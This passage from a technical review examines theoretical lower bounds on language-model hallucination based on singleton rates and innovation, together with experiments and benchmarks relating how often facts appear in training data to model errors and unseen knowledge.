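To introduce the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Each training example pairs a question with either its right answer or "I don't know." A singleton here is a question that appears with its right answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, including those that abstain.

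What happens with unanswered questions is the key to the proof. Since the training data contain nothing about the right answer, Kalai and colleagues point out that one can imagine choosing it only after training has finished. A classifier that rejects all 365 dates for an unknown birthday then misclassifies every valid example, and one that accepts all 365 misclassifies every wrong one. Accepting some of the dates does no better on average, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Twice its error is therefore about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability at least 99%,

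$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to each question: the right answer and "I don't know". For birthdays this term is 2/364, or 0.5%, so the new theorem mostly avoids the 2024 bound's problem with facts that have only a few hundred possible answers.

### The bound for birthdays

Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and that δ is 0.02. With N = 10¹⁰, the bound is

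$$0.20-0.0055-0.0017-0.02\approx0.173.$$

A base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, would then give wrong dates for at least 17.3% of birthday questions drawn from the training mix. The result depends strongly on N:

| Training examples about birthdays (N) | Allowance for sampling error | Lower bound on wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10⁴ | 0.903 | None |
| 10⁶ | 0.118 | 5.7% |
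| 10⁷ | 0.042 | 13.3% |
| 10⁸ | 0.015 | 16.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.002 | 17.3% |

For a bound on birthdays alone, N has to be the number of birthday examples, which is much smaller than the number of documents in the training text. Ten billion examples would be more than one for every living person, so one of the middle rows is probably more realistic.

The bound vanishes at N = 10⁴ because the proof uses very cautious margins. By Skorski's result, the singleton rate with 10,000 draws is typically off by less than one percentage point, so it would still estimate the missing mass well. A model trained on so few examples could easily give wrong answers 20% of the time, but the theorem would not guarantee that error rate.

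Readers can easily put the wrong singleton rate into the formula. The 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The formula uses singletons as a share of all training examples, which can be far smaller than their share of distinct facts. In Shakespeare's known works, words that appear exactly once make up 1.6% of all words but 46% of distinct words.

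Copied web pages reduce the singleton count, which makes the lower bound too low but still valid. Facts wrongly counted as singletons, however, can push the bound above the true error rate.

The theorem has a second half, an upper bound. Some efficient algorithm achieves perfect calibration and, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \le\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{\mathrm{sr}}{|E|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N},$$

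where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with N = 10¹⁰ this is 19.96%. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data and guesses uniformly at random on the other questions, except when it abstains, which it does as often as the training data. Nobody has shown that a real model does as well, so this half of the theorem is no upper bound on the errors of ChatGPT or any other particular model.

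The theorem counts wrong answers even when the model has little confidence in them. When the memorising algorithm guesses an unknown birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, so anyone who could see these probabilities would know not to trust the answer. Such errors are confident only in the looser sense that the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. For a confidence threshold of 50%, for example, the theorem gives no lower bound on R_t.

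### What abstention and familiar facts change

A model could memorise every birthday in its training data and answer "I don't know" about all the others. It would never be wrong, and its confidence would be perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but its δ in the formula would be large. If the missing mass is 20% and the training distribution always gives a date, the model abstains in 20% of cases where that distribution would not, so δ is 0.20 and the lower bound falls below zero.

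For this reason, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training, the later stages of training, can teach a model to abstain more often than its training text did. They conclude that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

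Abstention and familiar facts both fit into a sum over questions c. Let μ(c) be how often question c comes up, a_c the chance that the model answers it, and w_c the chance that an answer is wrong. The share of questions that get a wrong answer is then

$$\text{err}(\mu)=\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}\mu(c)\,a_c\,w_c\;+\;\sum_{c\ \text{unseen}}\mu(c)\,a_c\,w_c,$$

where "seen" means that the training data contain the answer. The singleton-rate theorem concerns only the second sum. It applies when the questions come from the training mix and the model abstains about as often as the training data.

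In an invented example, 20% of the birthday questions in the training mix concern unseen facts. A base model answers every question, and 2% of its answers about seen facts are wrong. Post-training teaches it to abstain on 70% of questions about unseen facts and, as a side effect, on 5% of questions about seen ones. Suppose also that only 5% of real users' questions concern unseen facts.

| Model and question mix | Errors on unseen facts | Errors on seen facts | Total |
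|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, training mix | 19.9% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| After post-training, training mix | 6.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| After post-training, real use | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.3% |

In the last row, most of the errors are on facts in the training data, and the singleton rate doesn't help estimate these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these all appear many times. But models can repeat mistakes from the training text or fail to store a fact that they met several times. They can also fail at tasks even when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

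The real mix of questions could also produce a higher error rate than the training mix. Kalai and Vempala give the example of completing the sentence "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. If every request were like this, any model that answered would have a very high error rate. At the other extreme, if every question already contained the relevant fact, the model could answer without inventing one.

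For a model that abstains, a bound based on how often it answers is more useful than one based on calibration. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives such a bound for questions with m equally likely answers:

$$\text{share answered wrongly}\ \ge\ \text{share answered}-\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln m}.$$

I is the amount of information that the trained model contains about the right answer. The fraction is an upper limit on how often the model can be right, however long it reasons, as long as it gets no new information. For an unseen birthday, I is zero and m is 365, so the limit is 11.7%. A model that answers 60% of such questions must therefore be wrong on at least 48% of all such questions, but if it answers only 10%, the limit doesn't guarantee any errors. The limit is loose, since a blind guess is right only once in 365 times. To use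 it, a tester must know which questions concern facts that the model has no information about.

### Measuring novelty instead of calibration

The kind of calibration that Kalai and Vempala require is hard to measure because a model can express one fact in many ways. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They replace it with what they call innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Someone with the training data can estimate this probability directly by sampling statements from the model and checking how many are new.

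Let v be the innovation rate, K the largest possible number of true statements and u the number of statements absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava proved that, with probability at least 1−ε,

$$h\ \ge\ v\left(1-\frac{K}{\varepsilon u}\right).$$

At most K statements are true, and the u statements unseen in training are all equally likely to be among them, so each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/u. So on average, at most a fraction K/u of the model's new statements are true. Markov's inequality then gives an upper bound on this fraction that holds with high probability.

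Suppose there are one million true statements and a billion unseen ones, so that K/u is 0.001. Then, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. If 10% of its output is new, at least 9.8% of its output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Under these assumptions, the model can be sure of avoiding false statements only if it produces nothing new.

This proof drops the half of the regularity assumption that requires unseen statements to have the same expected probability in future text. It still requires them to be equally likely to be true. Without the dropped condition, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term of K(n+1)/(εu), which grows with the number of training documents, n. In the example, this term makes their bound vacuous once there are 999 documents, which could suggest that enough training data would eliminate false statements. Das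 and Srivastava's bound does not contain n, so a larger corpus helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

They can also convert their result into a bound based on missing mass, but this makes the bound depend on miscalibration again and divides the missing mass by K+1. In the example, a missing mass of 20% would give a lower bound of at most 0.00002% on the rate of false statements, and any realistic miscalibration would eliminate even that. Their result is therefore useful to someone who can measure innovation, but it gives no practical way to get an error rate from the singleton rate without calibration.

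Innovation and false statements are closely linked partly because of how the framework defines a "fact." Das and Srivastava explain that a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

Their main experiment has a similar limitation. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then labelled about 900 generated texts by hand and also used four language models to judge the output. The share of failures closely tracked the innovation rate for every judge. However, the judges decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured how often the models wrote something unlike a review rather than how often they said something untrue.

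### When some unseen statements are likelier to be true

Both proofs assume that a model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. This is nearly right for exact birthdays but not for many other facts. Someone who has never read where an Icelandic author was born could guess Reykjavik and have a decent chance of being right.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, worked out what happens when this assumption fails. They were interested in scientific discoveries, which by definition are true statements absent from the training data. They point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model can hardly ever produce one, whatever its training algorithm, because every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true.

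Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups. A relatively small "frontier" contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The vast remainder still satisfies the regularity assumption. If a model draws its new statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of true statements to false ones lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). With α = β = 0.5, for example, the model produces one true statement for every false one on average. If the best candidates are 90% likely to be true, it can average up to nine true statements for every false one.

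The singleton rate then bounds discoveries as well. Let λ be the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out the terms for miscalibration and sampling error,

$$\alpha(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sr}\ \lesssim\ \text{expected share of discoveries}\ \lesssim\ \beta\,\mathrm{sr}.$$

With a singleton rate of 0.20, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, between 1.4% and 10% of the model's output would be discoveries. The bounds also require that the model never gives a frontier statement the same probability as a statement in its training data, or the calibration argument could mix the two groups.

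A calibrated model still assigns about sr of its probability to unseen statements, but up to a fraction β of that can now go to true ones. The lower bound on the rate of false statements therefore falls to about (1−β)·sr, which in the example is a drop from roughly 20% to 10%.

For exact birth dates, β would be close to 1/365 and the original bound would barely change. For birthplaces, professions or a drug's likely side effects, β could be much larger, so the singleton rate alone could overstate the minimum number of errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice.

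## Experiments on how training frequency affects errors

No real training text exactly meets the assumptions of the singleton-rate theorem, so researchers need experiments to test whether errors become more common as more facts appear only once. These experiments are hard to run on a large corpus because nobody can list every fact in it or control how often each one appears. Researchers have either built small training sets and set each fact's frequency themselves, or counted how many documents in an existing corpus are relevant to each benchmark question.

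### Training sets with a chosen singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact was a row of six entries: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They copied each row a random number of times and then drew 10,000 rows, with replacement, from the enlarged list. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, which has the density

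$$\frac{\gamma}{x^{\gamma+1}},\qquad x\ge 1.$$

With a small γ, a few rows have so many copies that they dominate the sample, and singletons (rows that appear exactly once) are rare. With a large γ, most rows have about the same number of copies, and nearly every row in the sample is a singleton. Changing γ therefore moves the singleton rate across almost its whole range while keeping the draws independent, as the theorem requires. Gaussian and Poisson distributions gave a much narrower range.

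Miao and Kearns trained bigram models on these samples. A bigram model chooses each entry based only on the one before it, so it may correctly follow an actor with a co-star and then pick a film that the co-star made with someone else. Each model generated 10,000 rows, and any row missing from the full list of true ones counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% at a singleton rate of 0% to about 50% at a singleton rate of 100%.

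For a calibrated model, the theorem would require a slope of about 1. But the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate in these models. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound can hold only if miscalibration is at least about 0.5. Taking the singleton rate alone as the minimum error rate would have been wrong by a factor of two. The slope of 0.5 can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, because Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore drew only qualitative conclusions.

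The number of distinct facts is also a confounding factor. In a sample of fixed size, more singletons mean more distinct facts, and a bigram model that has seen more distinct films has more ways to combine them incorrectly. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the singletons themselves.

Miao and Kearns then tested Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large) on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and followed one of several templates. The training sets contained 10,000 biographies each and had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower singleton rates, the models again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

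### Fewer hallucinations from a less calibrated model

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so making a model less calibrated might reduce its false statements even if the singleton rate stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some of the training examples. In the bigram models, they added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring entries in 312 of 5,000 training rows, or about 6%, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. Adding an extra count for all 5,000 rows had no effect, because the increase cancels out when the counts are converted to probabilities.

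They ran a similar experiment with T5-small at a singleton rate of 27.65%. In the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated biographies, so that it reproduces them more often and produces fewer of the statements it is unsure about. This model is a milder version of the one in the previous section that outputs "yay" 99% of the time.

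The 40% applies only to text the model writes unprompted. Miao and Kearns also asked the models to complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", which is closer to what users do. On these prompts, the error rate stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, so the lower hallucination rate would not have helped someone asking for a birthday. An ordinary training run continued to improve slowly on the same prompts.

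The timing of the repetition mattered too. Repeating examples late in training helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating them at the start instead cut the GPT-2 models' hallucinations by 8–10%. Repeating them at both points helped none of the four models. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the smaller GPT-2 figure is probably the better guide to what this method could achieve.

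The repetition also illustrates the problem with copied text discussed earlier for butterflies and web pages. Miao and Kearns counted singletons before repeating any biographies. If they had counted afterwards, the 500 repeated biographies would have counted as 5,000, the training set would have totaled 14,500, and the singleton rate would have dropped from 27.65% to about 18%, even though the repetition added no new facts.

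These experiments are good evidence that the singleton rate affects hallucination in the direction the theorem predicts, because Miao and Kearns set the frequencies themselves and had a complete list of the true statements. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a large model. The Transformers had fewer than a billion parameters each and learned one kind of fact from 10,000 short texts. A large model is trained on the same fact in many wordings, often next to related facts, and post-training then changes how often it answers. The experiments also didn't measure confidence or let the models abstain, so the results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the confident errors of a deployed model.

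### When unseen statements can be true

Uzunoglu and colleagues predicted that singletons also lead to discoveries, and they tested this with chemical formulas, which have patterns that invented biographies lack. They gave each model a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, then asked it to name the material. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

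The training sets had singleton rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, each with 10,000 examples for a first stage of training and 4,000 for a second. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, found the exact formula for 21.3% of the test materials at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Most of the gain came between singleton rates of 50% and 100%. Removing the crystal structure from the input lowered all the scores but barely changed the gain, which was 6.7 percentage points instead of 6.5.

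In a second task, the models had to propose a single edit to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would change its activity in three types of human cell by requested amounts. Discoveries again rose with the singleton rate for both models tested, gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also controlled for the confounding factor in the film experiment. They built new training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements and differed only in how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate, so a greater variety of training examples cannot be the whole explanation.

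For materials held out of training from the same 2024 copy, discoveries and hallucinations both rose with the singleton rate. This fits well with Miao and Kearns's result, since in both experiments more singletons led the models to produce more unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false for films and biographies, but a fair number are true in chemistry.

The pattern was different on the 2025 materials. About 98–99% of what the model proposed was unseen at every singleton rate, so that share could hardly grow. Instead, hallucinations fell as discoveries rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the change in the question mix, since the newer materials contain quite different proportions of the elements. A higher singleton rate can therefore go with more errors on one set of questions and fewer on another, even for the same model.

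Repeating the examples weakened the effect. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped at low singleton rates but hurt at high ones. Together with the biography results, this suggests that repeating examples can suppress both true and false new statements, which would be a serious drawback of using repetition to reduce hallucination in a model meant for research.

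Two definitions in the materials task limit its comparison with Miao and Kearns. A singleton is a combination of elements that appears once, rather than a fact that appears once. Water and hydrogen peroxide share one combination, hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set with a singleton rate of 0% can still consist entirely of materials that each appear once. The test also counts any formula other than the recorded one as a hallucination, even if the proposed material would meet the request.

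### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents in real pretraining text that were relevant to questions from two benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A document is relevant to the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

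The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues picked 300 questions from TriviaQA, read one supposedly relevant document for each, and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. A count of 30 therefore includes perhaps ten documents that give the answer.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. The largest model in the study, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The smaller BLOOM models and a second family, GPT-Neo, showed the same trend at lower accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

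In any group of questions, the share that a model fails to answer correctly is an upper bound on its rate of confident errors, because every confident error is one of those failures. For questions with about ten relevant documents, that bound is 75%. It is probably quite loose, since it also counts wrong answers that the model had little confidence in.

The curve also provides little evidence about singletons and none about missing facts, which are the facts most relevant to the theorem. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because these were probably entity-linking failures, and left out ranges of the curve with fewer than 500 questions. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

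Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. The human annotators of Natural Questions, who could read the relevant Wikipedia page, were most accurate on the rarest facts, so it is unlikely that the questions were badly worded or hard to understand. Rare facts could still be harder to remember for some reason other than their rarity.

Kandpal and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two models and comparing them. They trained the first, which had 4.8 billion parameters, on a web corpus called C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, chose 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of the chosen questions, about 30% of the corpus. They trained the second model on the rest. It did far worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference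 was small on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly. The experiment therefore shows that relevant documents in the training data improve accuracy on common facts, but it had little chance of showing this for rare ones.

The count needs to cover both entities in a question. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number of documents that mentioned just one no longer predicted accuracy. A fact can therefore be rare even when it is about a famous person.

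Errors also depend on which entity is the subject of a statement, which a count of training documents mentioning both entities does not capture. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, could judge if statements were true. The 13-billion-parameter version accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego, even though the same documents mention both brothers and the count is therefore the same. More generally, OLMo 2 was more likely to recognise a fact when its subject was the more common of the two entities.

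### Larger models and search

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. If this trend continued, matching the accuracy of humans or a strong specialised system would require over 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the size required, and this thousandfold difference is a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation. The extrapolation also assumes that the training data and methods stay as they were for BLOOM.

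Giving the model relevant text was far more effective. Kandpal and colleagues used a simple keyword search to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt, and the GPT-Neo models became more accurate at every document count, especially on rare facts. When they instead supplied a paragraph known to contain the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts, as it had been for the human annotators. With the keyword search, some dependence on frequency remained because the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

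### What newer models do with rare facts

BLOOM dates from 2022, but the dependence on frequency also appears in newer models. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the analysis. It studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, and used a language model to check that each document it counted answered the question. For models with about two billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with 51 or more supporting documents as on questions with 1–5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered at most about 1% of questions correctly and showed no such trend.

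Gu and colleagues also kept the questions that Kandpal and colleagues had to discard. They found no supporting document for 34% of Natural Questions, and on these a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact right answer only 0.8% of the time. This result strongly supports the theorem's premise that a model can rarely guess a fact missing from its training data. On questions with a supporting document, the same model was right 19.6% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about 61% of its failures were on facts that its training text contained. For a model this small, an estimate based only on missing facts would leave out most of the errors.

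In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the whole pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 for entities whose names appear exactly once, and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from the passages that mention them.

| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, entities seen once | Accuracy, frequent entities |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.6% | 86.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 60.9% | 87.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 68.2% | 92.2% |

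These scores are well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the models seem to learn something from a single mention. But a model can often eliminate implausible options without knowing the answer. Ye and colleagues also wrote questions about events after OLMo 2's release and kept only those that all three models consistently got wrong when given no options. The largest model still chose the right answer for about 44% of them once it was given options. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of the 68.2% may be informed guessing.

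Small models still do very badly on rare facts when they aren't given answers to choose from. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) reports scores on PopQA, a benchmark about entities that range from famous to obscure. OLMo-2-1B correctly answered 74% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in text, but only 13.9% of all questions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in other languages too, and that this pattern appears early in pretraining.

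The leading models know far more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When they reasoned first, they failed on only 11–12%. This doesn't contradict the previous section's limit on what reasoning can achieve, because that limit applies to facts the model has no information about. Less popular facts were harder to recall, so frequency still matters for facts that a model has stored.

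*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested long-tail facts for which several documented accounts exist. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer, but the best, Kimi-K3, gave a complete set only 52% of the time. Open models with fewer than ten billion parameters gave a complete set for about 5% of facts on average. No model in use has close to 10¹⁸ parameters, so the extrapolation from BLOOM was a poor guide to how models would improve. Unlike these accuracy scores, newer benchmarks also count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

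### Popularity as a substitute for document counts

Document counts are useful because they let a tester sort questions by rarity and measure the error rate in each group. If μ(b) is the share of real questions that fall into group b, the overall rate of confident errors is

$$R_t(\mu)=\sum_b \mu(b)\,R_t(b).$$

A tester can then include many rare questions and correct for this by weighting each group's results by its share of real user questions. The resulting estimate has the usual sampling error and is valid only if the questions in each group resemble those that users ask.

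The companies behind most leading models do not publish their training data, so testers usually sort questions by the popularity of their subject, most often measured by views of its Wikipedia page. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B gave right answers for 5% of the least viewed subjects and 52% of the most viewed.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with mentions in training data for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They counted the mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train OLMo 3. The rank correlation between page views and mentions was 0.76 on average, on a scale where 1 means the two measures put items in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

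The high correlation partly reflects the sample, which contained only extremes. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most from a larger random sample. A measure that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlations within the groups were much lower, 0.41 for the common entities and 0.10 for the rare ones. For rare people, the correlation was 0.003, so page views were useless for telling which of two little-known people was mentioned more in the model's training data.

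Other comparisons vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their counts in a large training corpus. But the sample included few if any rare concepts, since the well-known video game Dark Souls was among the three least popular. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

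A model's own behaviour may be a better guide than page views to how often an entity appeared in training. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probabilities that 22 models gave to the names of entities, and the rank correlation between these probabilities and page views averaged 0.70. The paper did not compare either measure with training counts, but Mozafari and colleagues did this for a similar signal, a ranking made by repeatedly asking OLMo which of two entities was more popular. For rare entities, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.3 with training counts, which is weak but three times as high as the correlation for page views.

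Page views have another weakness that better popularity data would not fix. They measure interest in the subject of a question, but Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of a single entity stop predicting accuracy when the subject and answer rarely appear together. For example, a question about which primary school a famous singer attended would count as popular, although very few documents may mention that fact.

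Sorting errors like these tend to lower the measured rate of confident errors on rare facts. Suppose a model makes confident errors on 60% of truly rare facts and 10% of common ones, and 30% of the questions in each popularity group belong in the other. The tester would measure error rates of 45% for the questions labelled rare and 25% for those labelled common. If 90% of the questions a service receives concern rare facts, these figures give an overall rate of 43%, when the true rate is 55%.

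Counts from a public corpus may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for TriviaQA questions in five corpora, including Wikipedia and several large collections of web text, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between them. A tester could therefore sort questions for a closed model by their counts in an open corpus, at least for facts as common as those in TriviaQA. However, Gottesman and colleagues found that the precision of a plain text search could fall to 27%, partly because the same name can refer to different things, as "Buffalo" can mean a city or its football team. Their index, which identifies the entity each mention refers to, kept precision above 97%, but it covers only Wikipedia.

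## Sampling one model many times to estimate what it has not said

Even when a company keeps its training data secret, anyone with access to the model can ask it the same question thousands of times. The answers form a sample, as Corbet's butterflies did, and those that appear only once are evidence that the model could give others. The missing mass here is the probability that the next answer will be one the model has not given before, so it is a property of the model's output rather than of its training text.

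### Counting the theorems and diseases a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models to list mathematical theorems and human diseases, and estimated how many more each model could have named. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps. First, they sent each model the same request, 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems and 3,000 times for a list of 50 diseases. Second, a program looked up each name in outside sources, such as Wikipedia for theorems and the Disease Ontology for diseases, and discarded any it could not find. Third, it merged different names for the same item, so that "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" counted as one. Fourth, it counted how many items appeared once, twice and so on. Finally, they used a smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to predict from these counts how many new items would appear in 100 times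 as many further queries, and added that number to the number of items already named to estimate the total.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
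| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The estimates change some of the rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Gemini 1.5 Flash named more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, but its estimated total is less than half of DeepSeek-V3's. The rankings can reverse because the estimator gives a high total to a model with many items seen once and few seen two or three times, even if that model has named fewer items.

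Li and colleagues checked the estimator by hiding part of their data. They used a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain, and the predictions closely matched the actual counts. This is good evidence that the estimator works for new samples up to three times as large as the original. However, the totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times the original. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that reliable prediction is possible only up to a multiple of order log n, where n is the sample size. Here n is 600,000 theorem names, and its natural logarithm is about 13.

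Li and colleagues also found that the estimates level off when the multiple reaches about 80, which might suggest that the models have few theorems left to name. But the formula would level off whatever the models knew. It uses only the counts up to a cut-off, usually items seen eight times, and as the multiple grows with that cut-off fixed, the predicted number of new items approaches

$$8f_1-28f_2+56f_3-70f_4+56f_5-28f_6+8f_7-f_8.$$

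The large weights magnify chance differences. At a multiple of 100, the weight on f₄ is about −65, so if five more theorems happened to appear exactly four times, the estimate would fall by about 325.

Some of the published totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues counted theorems alone and then theorems together with lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, so the second total must be at least as high as the first. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they estimate 515 theorems but only 478 items in the wider count. For Mistral-7B, they estimate 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of any kind. With errors of this size, the 125-theorem gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that GPT-4o knows more, though GPT-4o also leads in the wider count of mathematical items, by 2,410 to 1,703.

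What a model lists also depends on the prompt and settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random) all raised both the observed counts and the estimates. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in its 30,000 lists and produced only 148 different theorems in all. The smallest Llama model produced seven times as many, but it is unlikely to know more mathematics than the far larger DeepSeek-V3. KnowSum is therefore better understood as an estimate of how many true items a model would produce in response to a particular prompt. Because the method discards every name that fails the check, it estimates unexpressed knowledge but does not put a bound on errors.

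### What the discarded falsehoods could reveal

Li and colleagues did not run the count on the discarded names, so the argument here is inferred from their method and is not one of their findings. The Good–Turing estimator can be derived for any class of items, including false ones. If f₁ is the number of false names that appear exactly once and n is the number of all names, true and false, then f₁/n estimates the probability that the next name will be a false one the model has not yet produced.

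Suppose a model gives 600,000 names, of which 60,000 are false, and 24,000 of the false names appear exactly once. About 10% of its output is then false. The next name has about a 4% chance of being a new falsehood and about a 6% chance of repeating an old one. This split could be useful to someone who runs a service, because a filter that blocks every falsehood found so far would stop the repeats but not the new ones. The smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator could predict how many different falsehoods would turn up if the test were a few times longer.

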